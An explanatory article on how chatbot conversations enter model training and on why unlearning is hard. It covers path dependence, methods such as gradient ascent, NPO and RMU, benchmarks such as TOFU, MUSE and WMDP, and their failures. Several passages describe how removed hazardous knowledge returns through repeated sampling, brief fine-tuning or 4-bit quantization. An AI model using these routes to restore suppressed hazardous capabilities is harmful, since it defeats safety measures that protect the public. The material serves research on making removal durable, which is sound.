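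Some companies train their own models because having a model look things up was not enough. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal coding system does not appear in public training data. Models that retrieved the system's documentation passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents with tools passed around 60% but took about two minutes per response. Thomson Reuters first tried light fine-tuning, which improved the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities. The company now takes a model with published weights, continues pre-training it on company data, and adds several later stages of training.

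Updating a model's weights for individual users still seems to be mostly a research topic, as in the simulated-user experiment. According to Hornstein, the startup First Person Labs is aiming for deeper personalisation than today's notes provide.

### What happens to conversations with the large assistants

Conversations with the big consumer assistants can change the weights of a model that everyone shares. The rules for personal accounts are described in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's Copilot pages. For Meta AI, they are described in Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) and a November 2025 fact-check by PolitiFact.

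| Assistant | When conversations may enter training | What opting out does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | By default | Keeps new conversations out |
| Claude (Anthropic) | If the training setting is on | Keeps new chats out, and stored chats out of future training runs |
| Gemini (Google) | If the Keep Activity setting is on | Keeps future chats out |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | By default for signed-in adults, except in certain countries and account types | Keeps future conversations out |
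| Meta AI (Meta) | By default | PolitiFact found no opt-out for chatbot users; people in the EU can object to the use of their public data |

The opt-outs have exceptions. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Feedback to Gemini can include the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety filters flag, for example to improve the models that detect harmful content. Data from business accounts is usually excluded by default, and OpenAI trains on it only if the organisation opts in.

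None of these companies promises a fixed delay between a conversation and its use in training, so users can't tell how long they have to change their minds. Storage periods give a rough idea of how long a conversation remains available. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* sets five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who do not. By default, Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months, and Google deletes Gemini activity after the same period. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

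Opting out does not undo past training. Anthropic is the most explicit, stating that a user's data stays in models it has already trained and in training that has already started. OpenAI and Microsoft promise only to leave out new or future conversations. Microsoft's wording used to be broader. According to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), the company said opting out would exclude "past, present, and future" data.

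Even if a company keeps a promise to leave stored chats out of future training runs, their influence may remain. In the earlier example, the company could leave the May conversation out of July's training data, but a run that starts from the June checkpoint would still inherit the conversation's effects. People can also ask for their data to be deleted, but Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that deletion rights are limited and that acting on such requests in the company's training dataset is complex.

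## Why can a record not simply be deleted from a trained model?

Deleting a record from a trained model is difficult because the record has usually affected what the model learned from other records. Suppose a program sorts the points 0, 5, 8 and 20 into two clusters so that the total squared distance between the points and the average of their cluster is as small as possible. The result is {0, 5, 8} and {20}, with a total of about 32.7. Without the 20, the result is {0} and {5, 8}, with a total of 4.5. Deleting 20 changes how the other points are grouped, even though 20 was in a cluster by itself.

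Subtracting a point from a stored sum removes its effect completely. The four points 0, 5, 8 and 20 add up to 33, and subtracting 20 leaves 13, the sum of the other three. If the program also stores the number of points, it can update an average the same way, by dividing 13 by 3. This works because each point adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever the other points are. A training record has no fixed effect, because the size and direction of each training step depend on weights that earlier records have already changed.

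### What a model memorises

The amount of training text that a model can reproduce word for word varies widely between models and between books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model would reproduce 50 tokens of it exactly at least once in 1,000 attempts.

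Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but a model with a low average can still have memorised nearly all of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across the collection. Yet its memorised passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. They also covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% to 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

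These figures are probably underestimates, because a passage that one test fails to extract may still be in the weights. When the test gave Llama 3.1 70B a longer stretch of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* as context, coverage rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. False alarms seem to be rare, since Cooper and colleagues found only copyright notices and popular quotations when they tested books published after the models' training.

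In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random sequences to measure how much a model can memorise. Random sequences contain no general pattern to learn, so whatever a model retained had to be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a lower bound of 2.00 bits per weight in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers attach to an existing model.

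At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights could hold about 14 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights. Spread evenly over 5.5 trillion tokens of training text, that capacity comes to about 21 bits for a 1,000-token document, whereas an ordinary text file uses 8 bits for a single character. So the model has to cover most documents through patterns they share. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they learned general patterns.

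### Content that many records share

Deleting one record may change almost nothing when many others contain the same content. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two passages from the novel *Beloved*. Both passages contain famous quotations that appear in many places online, so a model could learn them without training on the novel.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token texts that the models completed word for word. They then removed every exact copy of those texts from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the texts. Some of these texts had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping passages elsewhere in the data, and others followed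 a predictable pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the share to about 1%.

To remove the customer's May conversation, the company has to decide what counts as the same data. The medical details might also appear in a second conversation or in a summary that the assistant wrote. A search that is too narrow leaves those copies in the training data, while a very broad one also removes material about other people with the same illness.

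Shared content also makes it hard to remove a record's influence without damaging the rest of the model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) examines removal methods that deliberately make a model worse on the data it should forget. It proves that if this data is a random sample of the training set, such methods must make the model worse in general, because the sample statistically resembles the data the model should handle well.

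*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that most removal methods did worse on records that the model had strongly memorised, which are often unusual ones, such as a rare name paired with an address. A plausible reason is that a model trained without a weakly memorised record would behave much the same anyway, while removing a strongly memorised one requires a larger change in the model's behaviour.

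### The standard for successful removal, and its cost

In the four-point example, the forget set is {20}, the retain set is {0, 5, 8}, and the retrained reference is the grouping {0} and {5, 8}. For language models, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictions of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference on a set of test inputs. Removal succeeds if the average squared difference is below a chosen tolerance, even if the two models have different weights.

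This standard concerns the influence of particular records, and a model can meet it and still produce their content. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the new models served as retrained references, yet they still completed many of the deleted texts. Even a model that perfectly matches the retrained reference might therefore output a fact or passage that someone wants removed.

Retraining is also slow and expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights, whose data and checkpoints are public. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pre-training, mid-training and a short stage on long documents took about 47 of those days. Supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning took the other nine. The cost estimate excludes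 the research needed to develop the training recipe.

The work needed to remove a record therefore depends on where it entered training. If it was only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can start again from the checkpoint before that stage and repeat up to nine days of work. If it was in the pre-training text, the developer has to redo everything. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that pre-training the 32-billion-weight model used 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity, nearly three-quarters of the total for the final training runs of the Olmo 3 family.

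Leading commercial models cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI spent $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train its 2025 model Grok 4. The estimate is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements from the company. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold each year.

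Handling removal requests in batches would spread this cost. But even with a model of Olmo 3's size, each person's data would keep influencing the public version until the batch closed and for about two more months while its replacement trained.

### The order of training affects removal

Developers therefore look for methods that change the finished weights using only the forget set. The simplest method runs a training step in reverse, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. The result depends on the order in which the model learned its data.

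The one-weight model from the first section shows why. A record pairing the input 2 with the output 6 moved w from 1 to 1.8. With the same learning rate, a second record pairing 1 with 9 then moves w to 2.52. If the records arrive in the opposite order, w ends at 2.28. Getting a different model from the same data in a different order is called path dependence.

Suppose the developer has to remove the record pairing 1 with 9. The reference model, retrained on only the other record, has w = 1.8 whichever order the original training used. One reversed step reduces 2.52 to 1.87 and 2.28 to 1.61. This widens the gap between the two models from 0.24 to 0.264, and every further step multiplies it by 1.1 again, so at most one of them can match the reference after the same number of steps. If the developer knew that the unwanted record came last, a short calculation or a saved checkpoint would recover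 1.8 exactly, but the developer cannot tell the order from the finished weight alone.

Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear regression, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. Their models have more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then both take the same reversed steps on the forget set. After enough steps, the difference between their predictions grows at least in proportion to (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, where t is the number of steps and r is a positive number that depends on the step size, the forget set and the initial difference between the models.

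With r = 0.1 and t = 50, the growth factor is 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117, so the gap of 0.24 in the one-weight example would grow to about 28. By then both weights would be below −750, so nobody would run the method for that long. In practice, it matters whether real models already drift apart during the first few steps.

To find out, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, on four small datasets. These taught general instruction following, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The researchers placed the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. This produced four versions of each model that had learned the same material. They then tried to remove the refusals with three methods, applying each method in the same way to every version.

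The versions diverged within a few steps, even when two of them had given nearly identical predictions beforehand. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the drop in accuracy after removal varied by over 20% between orderings. Because the other three datasets kept their order, all four versions of a model have the same reference, which is the model retrained without the removed data. The four versions cannot all have matched it, but the experiment did not measure which came closest.

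Recently learned data was usually the slowest to remove. On the Llama model with 8 billion weights, reversing training steps lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. On the largest Qwen model, two of the three removal methods made refusals more likely when the model had learned them last. The researchers report this "recency effect" in all but one of the 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores show two exceptions. They do not know what causes it. Slower removal often did less damage to the model's other abilities, so neither order of learning is clearly better for removal.

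The training order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model with 3 billion weights two wordings of the same unwanted answer, then removed one of them. Both wordings became less likely with two of the six training orders, but only the removed one did with the other four, so an auditor who tested only the removed wording would have passed all six.

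In experiments on image classifiers, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* shows that unlearning the same samples in a different order changes the balance between what the model forgets and what it keeps.

The theorem covers only linear regression, and the tests on language models used a few thousand examples per stage, far fewer than in pre-training. The theorem also applies only to methods that use just the forget set and ignore the training history. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use retained data, change the original training to prepare for later removal, or rely on certified procedures, which give a mathematical guarantee under stronger assumptions about the model or access to its data.

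### When the model and the record are not enough

Besides the path dependence that lets the same data produce different models, different datasets can produce the same model. An unlearning method that has only that model and the forget set may then have no way to find the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced.

Suppose a company keeps only the two cluster averages from the opening example, 4.33 and 20, and has to remove the point 20. If the original points were 0, 5, 8 and 20, retraining without the 20 gives averages of 0 and 6.5. If they were 4, 4, 5 and 20, the stored averages are the same, but retraining gives 4 and 5. Any method that uses only the stored averages and the deleted point has the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot return the right answer for both.

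*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses this kind of collision to prove a general limit. No method given only the trained model and the records to be deleted can closely match retraining for every learning procedure, dataset and request without making the model useless. One example is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Removing a single record can change the result of retraining by any amount, so no fixed guarantee is possible for this classifier.

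Radić and colleagues also calculated how much extra information a model would have to store. Consider a program that learns a pass mark from 1,000 exam results and stores only the lowest passing score. If the student with that score asks for their record to be deleted, the new pass mark should be the next-lowest passing score, which the program did not keep. Suppose there are 1,024 times as many possible scores as records. In the datasets they construct, the ordinary model then contains 10 bits of information about its data. To support exact removal of up to 100 records, it would need at least 1,000 bits.

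A model that lets records be removed on request, without using stored data, may have to retain more information about the people in its training set than an ordinary model does. Otherwise, that information has to be kept elsewhere, such as in the original dataset or in checkpoints. A company that deletes its training files to protect its users' privacy may therefore lose the means to remove their data's influence from the weights.

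Removal is still possible in some cases despite this result. A model that stored its entire dataset could support any removal request, and Radić and colleagues note that existing methods can succeed when, for instance, the request is easy or the model barely changes in response. They have not yet calculated the requirement for modern large models, which already memorise some of their data. Whether a removal method could use that memorised data is an open question.

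In theory, removing records can also take much less computation than retraining. In *When to Forget?* (2025), Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues studied problems with a single best solution and removal methods that have no access to the forget set. They found three possible outcomes, depending on the number of records to remove, the complexity of the data and the strictness of the privacy requirement. Removal can require no less computation than retraining, only the addition of random noise, or much less computation than retraining. Training a language model does not meet their mathematical conditions, so a developer cannot use the result to predict which outcome to expect.

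### Removal from a system that keeps updating

A system with frequent updates quickly builds up a long training history. If Cursor's five-hour rounds ran back to back, a model would go through more than 140 further updates in the month after it trained on a record. The work by Yu and colleagues suggests that a removal method tested on a model with one training history may behave differently on a model with another, even if both histories contain the same data. A developer would therefore have to test the method on the checkpoint in use.

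Systems that learn from their own outputs have a further problem, because the remaining data may carry traces of the deleted record. In the customer's case, the May conversation could have affected the assistant's answers in June. If the company trained on those answers, or on users' reactions to them, retraining without the May conversation would not remove all of its influence.

A strict retrained reference would need new June data from an assistant that had never trained on the conversation. The company could pay to generate the model's own answers again, but it cannot find out how users would have reacted to answers they never received. For a system that learns from live use, the standard for successful removal may therefore be impossible to construct, however much the developer spends.

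Repeated removals may also make a model harder to change. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers that processed a series of removal requests. Each removal reduced the directions in which the weights could usefully move, and these restrictions accumulated until they limited later updates. The effect appeared across several model designs, datasets and removal methods. If it also occurs in language models, a company that honours each request separately could gradually become unable to teach its model anything new.

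## How well do methods for editing learned data out of a model work?

Methods that edit a finished model can usually stop it from producing the unwanted data in a standard test, but the data often comes back. It can reappear when someone asks the same question many times, trains the model further, or compresses its weights. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 prevent this more reliably, but they usually need more resources or weaken some of the model's other abilities.

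As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most of these methods fine-tune the model to lower a combined loss:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss falls as it gets better on the retain set. The developer chooses λ, which sets how strongly training protects the retained data. Methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

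### Gradient ascent

Reversing training steps on the forget set is usually called gradient ascent. If the model assigns probability p to an unwanted answer, ordinary training lowers −log p, while gradient ascent lowers log p. Training can keep lowering this forget loss forever because it has no minimum. The loss is −2.3 when p is 10%, −6.9 at 0.1% and −16.1 at 0.00001%.

The steps don't shrink as the model forgets, either. In a simple classifier, the push on the unwanted answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The factor is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.99 when p is 1%, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has already almost stopped giving. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse, because the model soon produces gibberish whatever the question. In one of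 the paper's tests, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got rapidly worse.

Adding a retain loss limits the damage. This loss can be ordinary training on the retain set, or a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on that set. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on news articles. The original model scored 55.2 on questions about the retained articles. The score fell to 0 with gradient ascent alone, to 34.2 with ordinary training added, and to 23.1 with the penalty added.

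### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)<sup>β</sup>)

If the developer sets β to 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and can't fall below 0. Training on an answer also changes the weights less as the model forgets it. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2p<sup>β</sup>/(p<sup>β</sup> + p₀<sup>β</sup>). This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it drops to 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀, and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth of p₀.

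For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their 2024 experiments, only NPO with a retain loss could make a model forget 10% of a dataset of invented authors while keeping most of the model's usefulness. But in *UNDIAL* (2024), Dong, Lin and colleagues found that NPO eventually collapsed too when training ran longer, so developers had to stop it at the right moment.

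### Representation editing

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer calculates and passes to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random target, and holds those for retained text close to their original values:

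loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retained text

Here h is the current activations at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the original ones. The random direction u and the number c set the target, α sets the strength of the retain loss, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences. If a layer had only two activations, with values 1 and 2 and targets 4 and 3, the forget loss would be 9 + 1 = 10. As this loss falls, later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for all forget-set text.

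RMU grew out of a method for removing hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. That version took its direction from the difference between a model's activations when it was told it was a novice and when it was told it was an expert. The benchmark, WMDP, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The method cut a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are closely related to the hazardous material.

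RMU moves all the activations for forget-set text to a single point. A newer method, from *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), tries to make a smaller change by removing only the information in those activations that predicts the next token.

### Self-distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's output probabilities. In self-distillation for removal, the model learns from an edited copy of its own outputs. UNDIAL, a method from Dong, Lin and colleagues, subtracts a number γ from the unwanted token's score among the model's scores for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

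Suppose the model completes a person's address with "Oak" at 90%, "Elm" at 6% and "Main" at 4%. With γ = 3, the new target is about 31% for "Oak", 41% for "Elm" and 28% for "Main". With γ = 10, "Oak" falls to 0.04%. The loss measures the gap between the model's current probabilities and this target. Because the target is fixed, training has an end point, unlike gradient ascent.

Dong, Lin and colleagues tested UNDIAL on a small language model that had memorised parts of its training text. A mild setting cut the measure of extractable text from 0.202 to 0.111 and lowered a text-quality score from 0.718 to 0.674. NPO did about as well at its mildest setting, but its quality score fell to 0.026 at the next setting up, while a much stronger setting of UNDIAL still scored 0.450. When gradient ascent reduced extractable text by about as much as the mild settings did, its quality score was 0.119.

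### Certified removal

None of these four methods comes with a guarantee. Certified removal offers one, which is that nobody could reliably tell the edited model from one retrained without the data. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

P(edited model is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The probabilities come from the random choices in training and removal. If ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one procedure than with the other, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the removal is exact. Xu and colleagues stress that exact removal means equal probabilities over all possible models, which is a far stronger condition than giving the same answers to a list of test questions.

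The one-weight model shows how a method can meet such a standard. Suppose it trains on both records, which pair 2 with 6 and 1 with 9. When the loss stops falling, w is 4.2. To remove the second record, the method uses the loss on the first, which at 4.2 has a slope of 9.6 and a curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) of 8. Subtracting 9.6/8 = 1.2 from w gives 3, exactly the weight that retraining on the first record alone would produce. With other losses, this step leaves a small error, and certified methods add enough random noise to hide it.

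The usual proofs assume that the loss has a single lowest point and that training got close to it. Neither is true of large neural networks. The method also needs the curvature of the loss for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights has a billion billion pairs, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the calculation as intractable for language models.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

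Without a guarantee, researchers rely on tests. Two of the most common benchmarks for language models are TOFU and MUSE, both from 2024.

The TOFU benchmark contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them in pre-training. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930, and the recorded answer is Moshe Ben-David. In one experiment, a model that had never trained on this author answered "Amos Golan". A successfully edited model should make a similar wrong guess.

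TOFU measures forget quality with a statistical test that compares the edited model's results with those of the retrained reference. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if both sets of results came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success, but it means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely when there are few questions, as when the model has to forget only two authors. A second score, model utility, measures performance on questions about retained authors and general knowledge.

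MUSE uses longer texts. One part uses BBC news articles, and the other tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the contents of a fan encyclopedia about them. One test gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. In others, the model answers questions about the removed and retained texts, such as which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A further test checks whether the model still shows signs of having been trained on the removed texts.

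A MUSE score can be too low. In the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the original model scored 58.4 on continuing the news articles. The reference model, retrained without the articles, still scored 20.8 because some of their wording is predictable. A method that brings the score to 0 has gone well below that reference.

TOFU and MUSE also both test the removal of data that the model learned in fine-tuning, just before the removal. Real requests often concern pre-training text that was followed by much more training. The order of training affects removal, so results on these benchmarks may not carry over to real requests. Real requests also don't come with a complete forget set.

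### Forgetting and usefulness

Recent results still show a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the MUSE news articles. The original model scored 0.38 on questions about the removed articles and 0.32 on questions about the retained ones. NPO lowered the score on removed articles to 0.23 and almost preserved the score on retained ones, at 0.30. A variant called BLUR-NPO lowered the score on removed articles further, to 0.12, but it also reduced the score on retained ones by a quarter, to 0.24.

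Success can also vary with the data. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trained a small adapter to remove the data, then compressed the model. With gradient ascent and a penalty for changing predictions on retained data, the model scored almost 0 on the Harry Potter novels, both for continuing removed text and for answering questions about it, and 50.3 on the retained material. On the news articles, the same combination left scores of 41.7 for continuing removed text and 53.7 for answering questions, so it had removed little.

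An unlearning method can score well on a benchmark and still break the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%, almost exactly the level of guessing. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked it to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish.

Some damage appears only in the answers to particular questions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how words from the data being removed can trigger a bad answer to a harmless question. If a company edited out the May conversation, for example, the assistant might get worse at answering other people's questions about the same illness.

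### Repeated sampling

Most benchmarks check only the model's most likely answer, but deployed chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness. Editing may make a sensitive word the second most likely choice instead of the first without making it rare. If the model picks that word, the rest of the removed answer often follows with high probability.

Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing an answer, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts does is 1 − 0.99<sup>128</sup>, or about 72%. The table gives their results on TOFU with fully random sampling. Higher numbers mean more correct answers, about the removed authors in the first two columns and about retained authors in the last.

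| Model | 1 attempt | Best of 128 attempts | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The table supports this for gradient ascent and NPO, which both leak more than the retrained reference. But the reference, which never trained on the removed authors, gets 62% with 128 attempts, so much of the apparent leakage is lucky guessing. Similarly, in the bus example, a model retrained without the article produced 669 in one of 64 attempts.

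RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during removal and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. It leaks far less than the retrained reference and does slightly better on retained questions. This is useful to someone who wants the answers never to appear, but it overshoots the standard of unlearning, because a model that had never seen the authors would guess right more often. RULE helped less on the MUSE news articles, where it still scored 0.50 with 16 attempts.

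### Further training

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless, unrelated tasks can also restore removed knowledge by accident. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that as few as ten unrelated examples can undo removal by RMU.

The strongest evidence comes from a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also reports. After applying removal methods, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on part of the data it was meant to forget, then tested it on the rest. The model recovered over 88% of the removed knowledge. Since the test answers weren't in the new training text, most of them must have survived in the weights.

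This is a particular problem for systems that keep learning. Suppose the company edits the May conversation out of its assistant in July and then continues its monthly training. The August version could start repeating the medical details even though nobody trained it on the conversation again. A test in July would not rule this out, so the company would have to test every new version.

Forgetting may be easy to reverse partly because the edit is small. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, standard NPO leaves the model at a point where slight changes to the weights can reverse the forgetting. But Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Distance Is Not Enough* that the total distance the weights move is a misleading guide to how durable an edit is. It mattered more whether the edit changed the weights that the forget set depends on and spared those used for the retained data.

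### Compression

Companies often quantize a model to save memory, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. This can undo the removal of learned data without any training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a group of weights whose largest value is 200. With 4 bits per weight, the allowed values are 25 apart, and everything between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If removal changed a weight from 5 to 8, quantization rounds both values to 0, which erases the edit. With 8 bits, the allowed values are only about 1.6 apart, so the edit survives.

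In 2024 experiments, unlearning methods with a retain loss, a training term that protects the model's other abilities, left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. With one version of negative preference optimization (NPO), the model's score for continuing the Harry Potter novels rose from 0.4 to 66.0 after 4-bit compression, while a reference model retrained without the novels scored about 14. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. The unlearning done by gradient ascent without a retain loss survived 4-bit compression, but only because the method had already destroyed the model. Developers keep edits small to protect a model's other abilities, and rounding to 4 bits erases small edits.

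A high forgetting score before compression doesn't predict whether the data will stay forgotten afterwards. *DurableUn* (2026) tested removal through adapters, and the method with the best score before compression was also the most fragile under 4-bit rounding.

Several methods from 2026 do better after compression. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of removed knowledge after compression to 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some of their usefulness. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the 4-bit model scored lower on removed MUSE texts than the retrained reference model on three measures and about one point higher on the fourth. Developers can therefore largely test for and fix the problem of compression, at least on these benchmarks.

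### Suppressing an answer and removing its source

An editing method can remove knowledge from a model's weights or only suppress it, meaning that the model stops giving the answer but the weights still contain what is needed to produce it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify methods by which of the two they aim for, with gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression. But a method that aims for removal may not achieve it, and knowledge returns easily, which suggests that gradient ascent and NPO mostly suppress it.

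Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something removes what it learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical predictions on both languages. Judged only by its outputs, the first model had forgotten Korean, but when both models were trained on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic.

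A third model, which started from random weights and also learned to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators had learned the same behaviour, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean came from their starting weights. Comparing an edited model's outputs with those of a retrained reference can therefore miss knowledge that remains in the weights. Measuring how quickly the edited model relearns the material is a better test, as long as researchers compare it with a model that never had the knowledge, since any capable model can learn new material.

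### More durable removal

The same experiment suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary method, then trained a new model from random weights to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new model learned the wanted behaviour and relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, so they could suppress unwanted abilities first at little extra cost.

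For other cases, Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the edited weights by mixing in random noise, then repairs them by imitating the undamaged model:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × noise

In UNDO, α controls the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. More damage makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. Olmo 3's pre-training and mid-training took about 47 days, so if the same computing ratio held, removal would still take four or five weeks.

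Those results come from small models. On a 2-billion-weight model tested with the WMDP questions, UNDO also slowed relearning, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, equal to 0.015% of its original training text. Distillation also can't make up for poor unlearning in the first step. When RMU left the arithmetic model weak at addition and subtraction, the distilled model was also less resistant to relearning.

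Other methods are designed to make the edit more durable. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues made models more resistant to relearning by pruning weights that matter for the data being removed but not for the data being kept. Models edited with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned removed TOFU answers more slowly than models edited with gradient ascent or NPO, though still faster than a retrained model.

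### When suppression is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing knowledge may be enough to block harmful answers, whereas data protection law may require strong guarantees that it has been removed. Li and colleagues propose that a company could offer an edited model to the public and an unedited one to approved researchers. This makes sense only if the company keeps the weights private.

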